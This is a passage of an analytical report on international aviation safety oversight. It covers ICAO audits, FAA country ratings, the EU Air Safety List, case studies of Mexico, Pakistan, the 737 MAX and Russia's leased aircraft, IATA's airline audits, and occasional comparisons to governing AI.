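Tengrinews reported that a concern about aircraft operations in neighbouring Kazakhstan dated from a 2009 audit. ICAO (2016) announced in April 2016 that the concern had been resolved, after help from donor states and international organizations. It had stayed open for about seven years, although ICAO defines such findings by their immediate danger.

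### Sharing inspectors

A country with two small airlines still needs people who understand pilot training, aircraft maintenance, airport design and air traffic control, but it may not be able to afford them or have enough work to keep them busy. Some small states therefore pool their experts in regional safety oversight organizations, which can inspect airlines, train staff and draft rules for several governments. Similar regional bodies investigate accidents.

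The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority serves a group of small island states. ICAO carried out validation missions for five island states in the region, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, on the same dates in 2022, and did so again in 2023.

A state that delegates the work to a regional body remains responsible for it. The state still needs enough staff to work with that body and act on its findings. For accident investigation, ICAO suggests that one to three people may be enough. If the regional inspectors report a dangerous airline and the government does nothing, the government has failed in its oversight, even if the inspection was competent.

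Governments also need a way to judge the regional bodies. ICAO began planning a scheme for this in 2017. It originally intended to recognize organizations, which would have been close to certifying them, but later decided to publish a score for how much confidence states can have in delegating particular tasks to them. States still decide for themselves whether to delegate. The assessments are voluntary, and ICAO charges fees to recover their cost. It completed the first one under the revised scheme in October 2024, for the East African Community's oversight agency, covering general criteria and airworthiness.

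### How much a score can be trusted

ICAO's tables list 36 general audits between 2022 and 2024, or 12 a year. At that rate, ICAO would need about 16 years to visit all 193 members once, compared with six years for the cycle that ended in 2010. It doesn't visit states in strict rotation, and audited Djibouti twice in 2022. Validation missions and document checks update some scores between audits, but other scores may date from before a regulator's director, budget and inspectors all changed.

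States can lengthen the gaps between audits by asking for a delay. ICAO counted ten postponements in the three years to 2024 and seven in 2025 alone. Under its current manual, ICAO can respond to repeated delays with a mandatory information request and eventually a significant safety concern. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of ICAO's monitoring work in 2026, sees "a clear need to explore the option of time thresholds" for old audit results, but ICAO has made no decision.

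ICAO's own figures suggest that regulators can change quickly, so an old score may be a poor guide to a state's current oversight. ICAO compared successive audits of the same state over ten years. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39 (44 per cent), by an average of 15.3. ICAO treats the net gain of 4.9 points as evidence that its audits improve oversight. Some of the movement may come from changes in the questions or in the auditors' judgment, which would also be a reason not to rely much on a single score.

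The world average also leaves out some countries. ICAO has never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen, and it has examined Afghanistan and Iraq only on paper, without giving them a score. The missing countries have little effect on most travellers, because the 187 states that ICAO has audited oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. But several of the missing countries have suffered long wars, so the average probably makes the world's regulators look slightly better than they are.

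Reliance on documents is harder to correct. ICAO found that authorities often write their guidance for air navigation inspectors to mirror the audit questions, without explaining what an inspector should verify or how. Such guidance may help an authority pass an audit but be nearly useless to an inspector. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same if its certificate depended on a published list of questions.

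ICAO has tried to make its auditors harder to satisfy. In 2026 it trained more than 110 of them to use new questions on safety management systems, the procedures airlines and airports use to find and reduce their own risks. The auditors practiced telling whether people use a process or it exists only formally. But they still have only about two weeks in a country, and they have to judge years of surveillance largely from the records the authority shows them. They can establish that an inspector visited an airline and reported faults, but it is much harder to tell whether she missed any others.

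## What happens to airlines whose regulator fails?

ICAO leaves it to other states to act against a weak regulator's airlines. The United States and the European Union both run permanent programmes to assess foreign regulators, and their markets are large enough for a poor assessment to harm those airlines. The American penalty mostly prevents a country's airlines from expanding their service to the United States, while the European penalty stops their existing flights to the EU.

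### The American rating

On 25 January 1990 a Colombian airliner, Avianca flight 52, ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The crash raised questions about how the FAA supervised foreign airlines, and that December *Newsday* ran a five-part series on the poor safety record of some of them. The FAA sent teams to examine the regulators in 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), and in August 1992 it made the visits a formal programme, known as IASA.

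IASA uses ICAO's eight critical elements but covers fewer areas than an ICAO audit. The FAA checks pilot and crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, but not airports, air traffic control or accident investigation. It assesses an unrated country after one of that country's airlines applies to fly to the United States or to carry an American airline's code. At least once a year, it also reviews the risk from countries that already have a good rating, and bad ICAO findings count against them, according to its policy statement in the Federal Register (2022).

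Kazakhstan went through the first steps of an FAA safety review in September 2026, after its airline Air Astana applied to fly to the United States. Trend's *FAA completes review of Kazakhstan aviation safety oversight* (2026) describes a five-day visit in which FAA experts reviewed the country's laws and its regulator's ability to apply them, visited Air Astana, and gave their findings orally on the last day. A formal notification and final talks about corrections must follow before the FAA issues a rating. The process can take more than a year. ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) reports that the FAA visited India in October 2021, returned to the case twice in 2022, and announced the result in April 2023.

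A country gets Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists five deficiencies, any one of which is enough for Category 2: missing laws, too little expertise or money, untrained staff, poor guidance for inspectors, and inadequate records and surveillance. Until 2000 the FAA had two failing grades, normally Category II for countries whose airlines already served the United States and Category III for the rest. *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2000) explains that the FAA merged the two because people thought Category II was better than Category III.

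The consequences still depend on whether a country's airlines were flying to the United States when the FAA assessed that country. They also depend on two common commercial arrangements. In a code-share, one airline sells seats under its own flight number on another airline's plane. In a wet lease, an airline hires an aircraft with its crew.

| Service | Effect of Category 2 |
|---|---|
| Existing flights to the United States | They continue at their current level, with closer FAA surveillance |
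| New routes, extra flights or other changes | The airline can't make them with its own aircraft and crews |
| First flights from a country that had none | The airline can't start them with its own aircraft and crews |
| New services on wet-leased aircraft | The airline can run them if the aircraft and crew come from a properly supervised US airline, or from a Category 1 country's airline with permission to serve the United States |
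| Code-shares with US airlines | No new ones; accounts differ on existing ones |
| Domestic flights and flights to third countries | No effect, unless they carry a US airline's code |

Airlines can still renew their permission for existing flights under Category 2, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Clarification Concerning Examination of Foreign Air Carriers' Request for Expanded Economic Authority* (1995), though people often call the rating a ban. Mexican airlines kept their existing US flights when the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, but the flight operations group OPSGROUP wrote that they were "now unable to access the major Mexico-USA market". "Ban" is a fairer description for a country with no flights to the United States, since its airlines can serve the United States only on somebody else's aircraft.

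The confusion over code-shares is harder to clear up. The overview in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* states that existing arrangements are frozen at their current level, but International Airport Review's *FAA has determined Pakistan's safety standards to be inefficient* reports that airlines from Category 2 countries can't carry US airlines' codes on any flight. Mexico's experience fits the stricter account. AviTrader (2023) reports that US airlines could "resume" selling tickets under their own codes on Mexican flights when Mexico's rating recovered, so they had evidently had to stop.

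### The European list

Airlines on the EU Air Safety List can't fly to, from or over the European Union. The EU created the list through Regulation 2111/2005 and first published it in 2006.

The European Commission decides which airlines go on the EU Air Safety List, with advice from the EU Air Safety Committee, a group of aviation experts from the member states. The committee normally meets two or three times a year and has special procedures for emergencies, according to the Commission's *EU Air Safety List*. Member states and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must send the Commission any safety information relevant to the list. The Commission then applies three criteria from an annex to the regulation: whether there is verified evidence of serious safety deficiencies at the airline, whether the airline is able and willing to correct them, and whether its home regulator is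 able and willing to make the airline do so.

Before imposing a ban, the Commission must give the airline the essential facts and a chance to respond, though it can move faster if the danger is urgent. It also consults the airline's regulator. If it concludes that the regulator can't supervise any airline properly, it bans every airline from that country, including those it has no evidence against and some it may not be able to name.

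An EU ban often starts with one airline and later extends to the rest of the country's airlines. The European Commission banned Air Tanzania alone in December 2024 (*EU updates Air Safety List*, 2024) and all other Tanzanian airlines six months later. It banned Angola's national airline, TAAG, in July 2007 and all Angolan airlines in November 2008. In July 2009 it allowed TAAG to fly to Europe under restrictions, according to the regulation's preamble as reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation. TAAG and a helicopter company, Heli Malongo, are now exempt from the Angolan ban. The Commission can therefore exempt an airline that proves itself safe even if it still distrusts the country's regulator. The FAA's country-wide rating doesn't allow such exemptions.

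After the Commission's forty-eighth update, published on 8 June 2026, the list had 154 banned airlines, 126 of them banned because the Commission distrusted regulators in 16 countries. Another 22 were Russian, and six came from Algeria, Zimbabwe, Venezuela, Iran and Iraq. Two more airlines, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, could fly to the EU only with specific types of aircraft. These figures come from the Commission's press release, reprinted in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026) reported the same figures in November.

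Listed airlines may also lose some business outside Europe. In a survey for the Commission early in 2026, only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline. But just 12 per cent check the list before flying, so many would presumably board one without knowing it was listed.

### Aircraft, airlines and regulators

European inspectors also carry out ramp inspections, spot checks of foreign aircraft between flights. An inspector might look at the pilots' licences, the emergency equipment and the visible condition of the plane. She can require a repair before departure if she finds a fault that makes the next flight dangerous. The participating countries share their results in a database.

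A ramp inspection checks one aircraft on one day. Inspectors can't see how a pilot passed his exams or whether the airline did past maintenance properly, and the programme's organisers stress that the checks are no substitute for a regulator's own supervision. The results become evidence about a regulator only when they accumulate. If inspectors keep finding worn tyres on aircraft from several airlines in the same country, the regulator there is probably not checking those airlines.

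EASA judges each airline separately. Since 2014 a foreign airline has needed EASA's safety authorization for commercial flights to the EU, in addition to its own government's approval. EASA refused one to Air Express Algeria, and the Commission added the airline to the list in June 2026. Air Algérie, which has the same regulator, kept flying. EASA's authorization was also decisive in Pakistan's case.

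### Mexico and Pakistan

The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, saying that the Mexican regulator fell short of ICAO's standards in several areas. It didn't publish the detailed findings, and no accident had prompted the decision. As travel between the two countries was recovering from the pandemic, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add any, a limit their American competitors didn't face. Delta had to take its code off flights operated by its partner Aeroméxico.

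Mexico had also lost its Category 1 rating in 2010, but had recovered it within months. This time recovery took more than two years. The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times under technical assistance agreements, and in 2023 the Mexican Congress amended the aviation law to strengthen the regulator. The FAA restored Category 1 that September, and Mexican airlines could again apply for new routes.

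Pakistan's licensing problems became public after a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) jet crashed in Karachi in May 2020, killing 97 of the 99 people on board. The next month the aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots had dubious licences, because other people had apparently sat their exams for them. This failure was much more specific than Mexico's and more alarming, because the regulator had certified people without knowing whether they were qualified. Foreign governments therefore could not rely on Pakistani licences, which Article 33 of the Chicago Convention would normally require them to recognise as valid.

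EASA suspended PIA's authorization within a week of the minister's speech, initially for six months, and Britain also stopped the airline's flights. The FAA put Pakistan in Category 2 in July, which cost PIA little at the time because no airline had scheduled flights between Pakistan and the United States. Europe and Britain were important markets, and Pakistani estimates put the lost revenue at around 40 billion rupees a year, roughly $140 million at the 2024 exchange rate.

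Pakistan cancelled some of the suspect licences and changed how it ran the exams. ICAO had raised a significant safety concern about Pakistan's licensing, and closed it in January 2022. Pakistan also passed laws in 2023 to separate the regulator from the operator of the country's airports, so that one body would no longer supervise itself. EASA lifted the suspension in November 2024, almost four and a half years after imposing it and nearly three years after ICAO closed its concern. PIA returned to Paris in January 2025, and Britain lifted its restrictions that July.

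| | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Main deficiency | Several shortfalls in oversight, with no detailed public findings | Fraud in pilot licensing exams |
| Commercial loss | No new US routes; US airlines' codes removed | All PIA flights to the EU and Britain |
| Main reforms | Stronger aviation law; FAA technical help | Licence cancellations; new exam procedures; separate regulator and airport operator |
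| Time to restoration | Over two years | Nearly four and a half years for the EU, about five for Britain |

The harsher penalty didn't lead to a faster recovery, but this doesn't show that milder penalties work better. Pakistan had more to fix, and it had to convince foreigners that its officials were no longer passing candidates who cheated. But PIA's losses were largely outside the airline's control. Its honest pilots lost their European routes too, and the airline could do nothing about the regulator except lobby the government.

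### Do regulators improve under pressure?

The FAA's evidence for IASA is a before-and-after comparison. In the programme's first years, the FAA found two-thirds of the authorities it assessed deficient. By 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA called "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness". The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists only Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the six states of the Eastern Caribbean authority in Category 2 as of April 2025.

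This comparison is weak because the countries in it have changed. Since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from the list after four years without relevant flights, code-shares or significant contact with the regulator. If 20 of 100 countries are in Category 2 and ten of those drop off the list, the share in Category 1 rises from 80 to 89 per cent without any regulator improving. Pakistan, which was in Category 2 in 2020, had dropped off this way by April 2025. The FAA also has no comparison group. ICAO was auditing the same regulators for most of the period, and some would have improved anyway as their airlines grew.

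Individual cases give better evidence because they show what regulators did. ICAO found two significant safety concerns in India in December 2012 and closed them the following August. The FAA still audited India a month later, and downgraded it in January 2014. The main finding was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Indian government records cited in Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in April 2015, after about fifteen months. The shortage had persisted after ICAO's intervention, and India dealt with it once the downgrade kept Air India and its competitors from expanding in the United States. The timing suggests that the penalty mattered, although India might eventually have hired the inspectors without it.

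The prospect of a downgrade can be enough to make a regulator act. Before the FAA's next visit, in November 2026, the Indian regulator carried out two rounds of intensive inspections, concentrating on Air India and IndiGo, and planned a third covering every airline. Officials said they had found serious problems and told the airlines to correct them. This could be real supervision or just preparation for the FAA's visit, and it will be hard to tell which until the visit is over.

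Kyrgyzstan's regulator suspended the operating certificates of five local airlines, leaving seven active, as part of its effort to end the EU ban, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Regulators don't usually like to shut down domestic companies, but this one did so to satisfy foreign authorities. The Philippines took five years, until 2015, to get all its airlines off the EU's ban list. Protothema's *EC updates its EU Air Safety List* (2015) reported that the EU's transport commissioner called the result an example for countries whose aviation industry was growing faster than their ability to supervise it.

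These are mostly success stories, which governments are keener to publicise. Exclusion has achieved much less in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. All four had country-wide bans, with a few exceptions, on the first EU list in 2006, and they still do. A government with few airlines able to fly to Europe loses little by staying on the list, and it may lack the money and trained people to get off it. The penalty seems to work best on countries that have valuable routes to lose and a regulator they can fix. In other countries, the ban still protects European passengers but not people who fly on the banned airlines at home.

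### Who judges whom?

Twelve of the 16 countries with country-wide EU bans are African, and African airlines have long complained about the list. The general objection is that large markets end up judging other countries' regulators. Any state may refuse a foreign airline whose regulator falls short, but a refusal by the United States hurts an airline far more than one by Sierra Leone. The large markets also have a commercial interest in the verdict. Mexico's airlines, for example, weren't free to expand while their American competitors were.

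The usual reply is that the FAA and the Commission apply ICAO's standards, which they didn't write alone and which nearly every country has accepted. A regulator can read those standards in advance and respond to the findings against it. ICAO's own audits also give some outside support for the pattern of European bans, since its two African regions score lowest on surveillance and on resolving safety issues. The FAA has also failed friendly countries and large trading partners. Israel was in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012, according to Claims Journal (2012), and it is hard to see that as an unfriendly state bullying a weak one.

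The reply weakens the charge of pure politics, but published standards still leave a lot of discretion. Even an average regulator fails many of ICAO's audit questions, so a determined assessor could find shortcomings almost anywhere. The assessor also chooses which countries to examine and how serious a shortcoming has to be before acting. The Americans and Europeans don't always agree. Bangladesh was in the FAA's Category 2 in April 2025, yet it has no country-wide ban in Europe. Suriname was in Category 1 on the same FAA list, and the Commission banned all its airlines two months later. One explanation is that the FAA and the Commission look at different evidence at different times, but a Surinamese airline would still have reason to question which of them had interpreted ICAO's standards correctly.

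Procedure limits this discretion better than the standards do. The EU publishes reasons for its decisions on individual countries, and its June 2026 update followed a unanimous opinion from the member states' experts, whose national airlines don't all compete on the same routes. The FAA decides alone and publishes a rating. In 2022 it announced that it would freeze a country's American flights and code-shares at their current level as soon as it notified the regulator of a reassessment, before reaching any finding. It suspended the change in August 2024 after questions about the policy. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) proposed instead to put an asterisk next to the country's rating, which would warn passengers that a reassessment was under way but leave the airlines free to expand until it was over.

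## How much of aviation's safety comes from this system?

Flying is far safer than it was when governments founded ICAO. But airliners crash so rarely that figures for a single year can mislead. Airbus' *Hull Losses* counts one commercial jet lost in 2023 and twelve in 2024, although the rate of such losses has fallen steadily over the decades. Five-year averages from the International Air Transport Association show one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (IATA, 2026).

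ICAO's own figures cover scheduled commercial flights:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 66 | 95 | 85 |
| Accidents per million departures | 1.87 | 2.56 | 2.2 |
| Deaths | 72 | 296 | 387 |
| Deaths per billion passengers | 17 | 65 | 78 |

The death rate was 50 per billion in 2022, according to ICAO (2024). It fell by two-thirds in 2023, then more than quadrupled by 2025. Fatal accidents dropped from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but more people died in 2025 because one accident killed 260 of that year's 387 victims.

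Definitions also affect the totals. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, far fewer than ICAO, but eight of them were fatal, twice ICAO's count. IATA includes some unscheduled flights and leaves out accidents with less serious damage. Its damage threshold of $1 million hasn't changed since 2005, so inflation has brought milder accidents into the count. Safety has therefore probably improved more than IATA's rate suggests.

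### Did accidents fall from 41 to 23?

Regroup Playbook credits ICAO's framework with reducing accident rates to historic lows. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) make a similar claim in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, the longer report behind their proposal. They write that under ICAO the number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite "a many thousandfold increase in passengers carried". They offer this as a reason to think a similar regime could work for AI.

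They cite the Aviation Safety Network, a database run by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. But the network first counted 20 fatal airliner accidents in 2019, with 283 deaths, according to the foundation's *Data Show 2019 Was 7th Safest Year in Commercial Aviation* (2020). The network may have added three accidents later.

A larger problem is that 23 can't be the number of all civil aviation accidents. ICAO counted 95 in 2024 on scheduled flights alone, and ICAO (2025) said that year's figures were lower than before the pandemic. The 23 are almost certainly fatal accidents to airliners. Our World in Data's *Global aviation fatalities per million passengers* (2024), which draws on the same database, says the database covers airliners for 14 or more passengers and leaves out corporate jets and military transports.

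The starting year, 1944, is also a poor choice because the war had disrupted civil flying and ICAO didn't yet exist. Governments signed the Chicago Convention that December, and it took until April 1947 for ICAO to come into being.

Comparing accident counts alone understates the improvement, because passenger numbers grew roughly 500-fold. Airlines carried about 9 million passengers in 1945, by ICAO's usual figure, and about 4.5 billion in 2019. The report's accident counts imply about 4.6 fatal accidents per million passengers in the mid-1940s and 0.005 in 2019, a fall of around 99.9 per cent. The fall per flight is smaller, because aircraft now carry many more people.

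Accident counts can also rank countries' safety in the wrong order. North American airlines had 16 accidents in 2025 and African airlines had seven, but Africa's rate was 7.86 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.68 for North America. Boatman's *Last Year Was Good For Airline Safety Despite Boeing Issues* reports that North America had 11 of the world's 20 fatal airliner accidents in 2019, many of them in rugged parts of Alaska and Canada. That count doesn't mean the American and Canadian regulators were the world's worst.

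Even a perfect series of accident rates couldn't isolate ICAO's effect. Jets replaced piston-engined airliners over the same period, and nearly every country joined ICAO, so there is no group of non-members to compare. The timing also counts against the audits as the main cause, because the five-year average of fatal accidents has been falling since the early 1990s (Flight Safety Foundation, 2022) and ICAO's mandatory audits began only in 1999. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports.

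### What else made flying safer

Some of the improvement came from better machines. Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and satellite navigation and radar make it much harder for a crew to get lost. Instruments now warn pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, once a common way for airliners to crash. ICAO recorded only one such accident in 2025, though it caused more than a tenth of the year's deaths.

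ICAO's contribution to safety can't be measured by subtracting that of technology, because ICAO also helped technology spread. American engineers developed the ground-proximity warning system, the FAA required it on large US airliners in the 1970s, and ICAO later wrote it into the international standards. Rich countries would probably have adopted the device anyway, but ICAO gave other countries a rule they could copy and a reason to do so.

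Airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy aircraft, drive away customers and raise insurance premiums. An insurer can also charge a careless airline more or refuse to cover it. But crashes are rare enough that an airline in financial trouble might skimp on maintenance for years without having one, so a regulator still has to inspect. Strong national regulators such as the FAA were inspecting airlines long before ICAO began its audits.

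Accident investigation is the part of the system that most clearly produces new knowledge. Herman (2012) recalls in *Assuring Safety in Aviation's Second Century* that the Chicago delegates wanted people in aviation to learn from accidents. Article 26 of the Convention requires the state where a foreign aircraft crashes to open an inquiry if the accident involves death, serious injury or a serious technical defect, and Annex 13 sets out how to conduct it. The operator's home state and the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can each send a representative, so the manufacturer's home regulator hears about a design fault even if the crash happened on another continent. The investigators publish their findings and recommend changes.

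Annex 13 makes prevention the only purpose of accident investigations and keeps blame and liability out of them. People are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission won't be used to convict them. Regulators can still punish gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing. The separation between investigation and liability is also incomplete. *The international air law dimension*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, finds that ICAO's annexes themselves affect pilots' criminal liability, mostly indirectly. A pilot in a country with aggressive prosecutors has good reason to be careful about what he tells investigators.

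IATA found that only 63 per cent of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 produced a report that met the Convention's requirements. The figure was 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States (Russia and some of its neighbours), 78 per cent in North America and 19 per cent in Africa. These figures are consistent with the poor scores for accident investigation in ICAO's audits. When a report is missing, airlines elsewhere can't learn from the accident.

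IATA gives a more direct example of standards that save lives when states follow them. ICAO's standards call for clear areas around runways and for nearby equipment that breaks on impact. In several recent accidents, aircraft hit rigid obstacles near the runway, and IATA thinks these obstacles probably made survivable accidents fatal.

### Do better audit scores go with fewer deaths?

ICAO has long argued that states' audit results are linked to their accident rates. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), ICAO's report on the early audits compared regions and found higher accident rates where states did worst at licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems. It also found that 68 per cent of the audited states had no formal programme for monitoring whether airlines followed the rules. Around 2011 ICAO again said that effective implementation, its main audit score, correlated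 with accident rates.

Comparing regions gives only a handful of data points, and regions differ in much besides oversight. Africa is the clearest case. Its two ICAO regions have the lowest surveillance scores, and between 2021 and 2025 its airlines had 7.4 times the world's average accident rate. But African airlines fly many turboprops, which have higher accident rates than jets everywhere. The African rate was 5.5 times the world average for jets and 3.9 times for turboprops, so the mix of aircraft explains only part of the gap. Weak oversight could help to explain the large gap that remains.

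The pattern is less consistent outside Africa. European states score much better on surveillance than those in Asia and the Pacific, yet European airlines had 1.11 accidents per million flights over the same five years, against 0.99 for IATA's Asia-Pacific region. European accidents were less deadly, at least in 2025, when IATA put the region's fatality risk at zero. Oversight may do more to prevent the worst accidents than minor ones, but a few years of data aren't enough to be sure.

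In a master's thesis at Purdue University, Tyler Spence (2013) compared countries and found that fatality rates fell as compliance with ICAO's standards rose. The result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that are mostly low but occasionally very high, as crash deaths are. They again found that fatality rates were related to compliance, and also to a country's GDP and population.

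This is better evidence than the regional averages because it makes compliance less likely to be just a sign of wealth. It still doesn't show that compliance caused the lower death rates. A government that can recruit honest, competent aviation inspectors can probably also build decent runways and run reliable weather services, and GDP is a crude measure of that ability. On the other hand, a crash may prompt a country to reform its regulator, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

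The scores may be unreliable. *Problematic international aviation safety data* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2025) examines ICAO's online compliance database in light of ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. Random errors in the scores would tend to hide a real effect of oversight on safety. If auditors marked a country down because it had recently had a crash, the effect would look larger than it is.

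Improving oversight probably reduces deaths, especially where oversight is weakest, and ICAO's standards and audits seem to have helped some countries do so. Nobody has shown how much of the long fall in accidents would have happened without ICAO.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States scores well in ICAO's audits, and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assesses other countries' regulators. Yet the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a design flaw that led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

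A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157, according to the insurer Allianz. The MAX was a new version of a design from the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. On both flights, MCAS relied on a single sensor that gave a false reading, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the crew lost control.

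The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. It had delegated much of the approval of the 737 MAX to them, including the safety assessment of MCAS. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA officials responsible for the aircraft didn't fully understand the change. They also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had never been told about it.

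Other regulators largely relied on the FAA. Under agreements with the United States, they *validate* an American design approval by concentrating on new features and on differences from their own rules, which avoids much duplicated work. But the description of MCAS they received came from the same process that had misled the FAA, and the European Union approved the MAX within weeks of the American decision.

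That trust broke down in three days. China and Indonesia grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA told foreign regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union grounded it anyway, while the FAA said it saw no basis for doing so. Canada followed on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two crashes. The United States, which had approved the design, was among the last to act, grounding the aircraft a few hours after Canada.

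The FAA then convened a Joint Authorities Technical Review, with experts from NASA and nine foreign regulators, including those of China, Indonesia and the European Union. Its October 2019 report found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. The reviewers also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA. They criticized the practice of examining each change to an old design separately, without enough attention to how the changes affected the whole aircraft and its crew.

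Foreign regulators stopped relying on the FAA's approval alone. EASA insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, reviewed related systems that Boeing hadn't proposed to change, and ran its own test flights. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Canada and the EU waited until January 2021 and added their own conditions, and Chinese airlines didn't resume MAX flights until January 2023. Congress tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who approve designs on the agency's behalf.

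An ICAO audit could have checked that the FAA had a procedure for supervising delegated work, but it would have been very unlikely to find the fault in MCAS. The case poses a problem for jurisdictional certification because only a few countries design large airliners, so one regulator's mistake spread to dozens of others that trusted it. Frontier AI developers are at least as geographically concentrated. Other states were able to limit the damage because they had kept the right to decide for themselves and enough expertise to do so.

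### Russia's leased aircraft

The MAX case was about a competent regulator that made a terrible mistake. In Russia's case the government broke the rules on purpose.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying more than 500 aircraft leased from foreign companies, many of them registered in Bermuda or Ireland. EU sanctions required European lessors to end their leases by 28 March. Bermuda suspended its aircraft's airworthiness certificates on 12 March, because it could no longer be confident that anyone was supervising them properly. Two days later President Vladimir Putin signed a law that let Russian airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them.

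Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft can't be validly registered in more than one state. The rule exists because the state that registers an aircraft is responsible for its airworthiness. After Russia re-registered the aircraft, Bermuda was still formally responsible for many of them but couldn't inspect them. Russia could, but sanctions had cut its airlines off from the manufacturers' parts and technical support.

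ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Russia in June 2022. That autumn its Assembly called on Russia to stop breaking the Convention, and Russia failed to win re-election to the Council. The FAA had already moved Russia to Category 2, and the European Commission had added 21 Russian airlines to its Air Safety List.

The safety measures did not get the leased aircraft back. Some lessors eventually accepted settlements from Russia's state insurer, but ICAO had no part in those. Russian airlines could still use the aircraft on domestic routes, and they had lost their flights to Europe and North America before the safety authorities acted, because governments there had closed their airspace in response to the war. The measures did still show other countries which aircraft to distrust, and gave them a legal reason to refuse those aircraft.

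In September 2026, ICAO's legal director, Michael Gill, complained that such disputes were a "distraction". According to CAPA, he listed quarrels over overflights, closed airspace, the shooting down of aircraft and environmental rules, and said they created political tension within ICAO's governing bodies. Governments that accuse each other in a dispute may have to vote together on the next technical annex.

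## What do the airlines' own audits add?

ICAO and the FAA judge an airline's regulator, but an airline that wants to sell seats on another airline's planes needs to know about that particular airline. A carrier with ten partners could have to host ten teams of inspectors asking much the same questions. In 2003 IATA, the trade body for more than 370 airlines, launched a common audit, known as IOSA, whose report all the partners can use. According to the background page *IATA Operational Safety Audit*, the programme aimed to make airlines safer through internationally harmonised standards and to eliminate redundant audits. IATA claims that it has eliminated more than 6,400 of them.

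### How an audit works

IOSA has 916 standards, according to an IATA fact sheet (2026). They cover an airline's management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin operations, ground handling, cargo and security. IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2024) says that they come mainly from ICAO's annexes and IATA's own publications. Where IATA bases a standard on both American and European rules, it uses the less strict of the two, so a well-regulated airline should already meet most IOSA standards.

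The airline must show that its manuals include each requirement and that its staff follow it. Auditors read records, interview managers and ordinary employees, and watch people work, including pilots on scheduled flights and in simulators. IATA plans at least 30 auditor-days for each airline, in a week when the airline is flying.

IATA used to rotate these audits among outside audit organizations, but it now does them all itself. The airline pays IATA the full cost.

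After the visit, the airline has 45 days to agree a plan for correcting each failure to meet a standard, including an analysis of its cause. IATA closes a finding only after checking that the airline has made the correction. A new applicant must have every finding closed within a year to join the registry. An airline renewing its registration must have them closed before its current registration expires, or IATA removes it from the registry, although IATA sometimes accepts a temporary fix for up to 180 days. Auditors also note departures from recommended practices, which the airline doesn't have to correct.

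Registration lasts 24 months. For a new airline, the period starts on the last day of the auditors' visit, so an airline that takes ten months to correct its faults is registered for only 14 months. During the registration period, an airline must tell IATA within 30 days about any accident, foreign ban, restriction on its operating certificate or serious financial trouble. IATA can then order another audit or suspend the registration.

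In 2022 IATA began moving to a "risk-based" audit. It ranks the standards as high, medium or low priority, first for the whole industry and then for each airline, and the auditors concentrate on the high-priority ones. Only the auditors see the ranking, so an airline can't prepare just for the questions it expects. The auditors also rate how well the airline's safety systems work in practice. First-time applicants are still audited against the full list of standards.

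IATA carried out 229 risk-based audits in 2025. They found twice as many failures on average as conventional audits, while checking fewer standards. Conventional audits probably spent a lot of time on things that were rarely wrong, though the auditors may also have become stricter.

### Why airlines sign up

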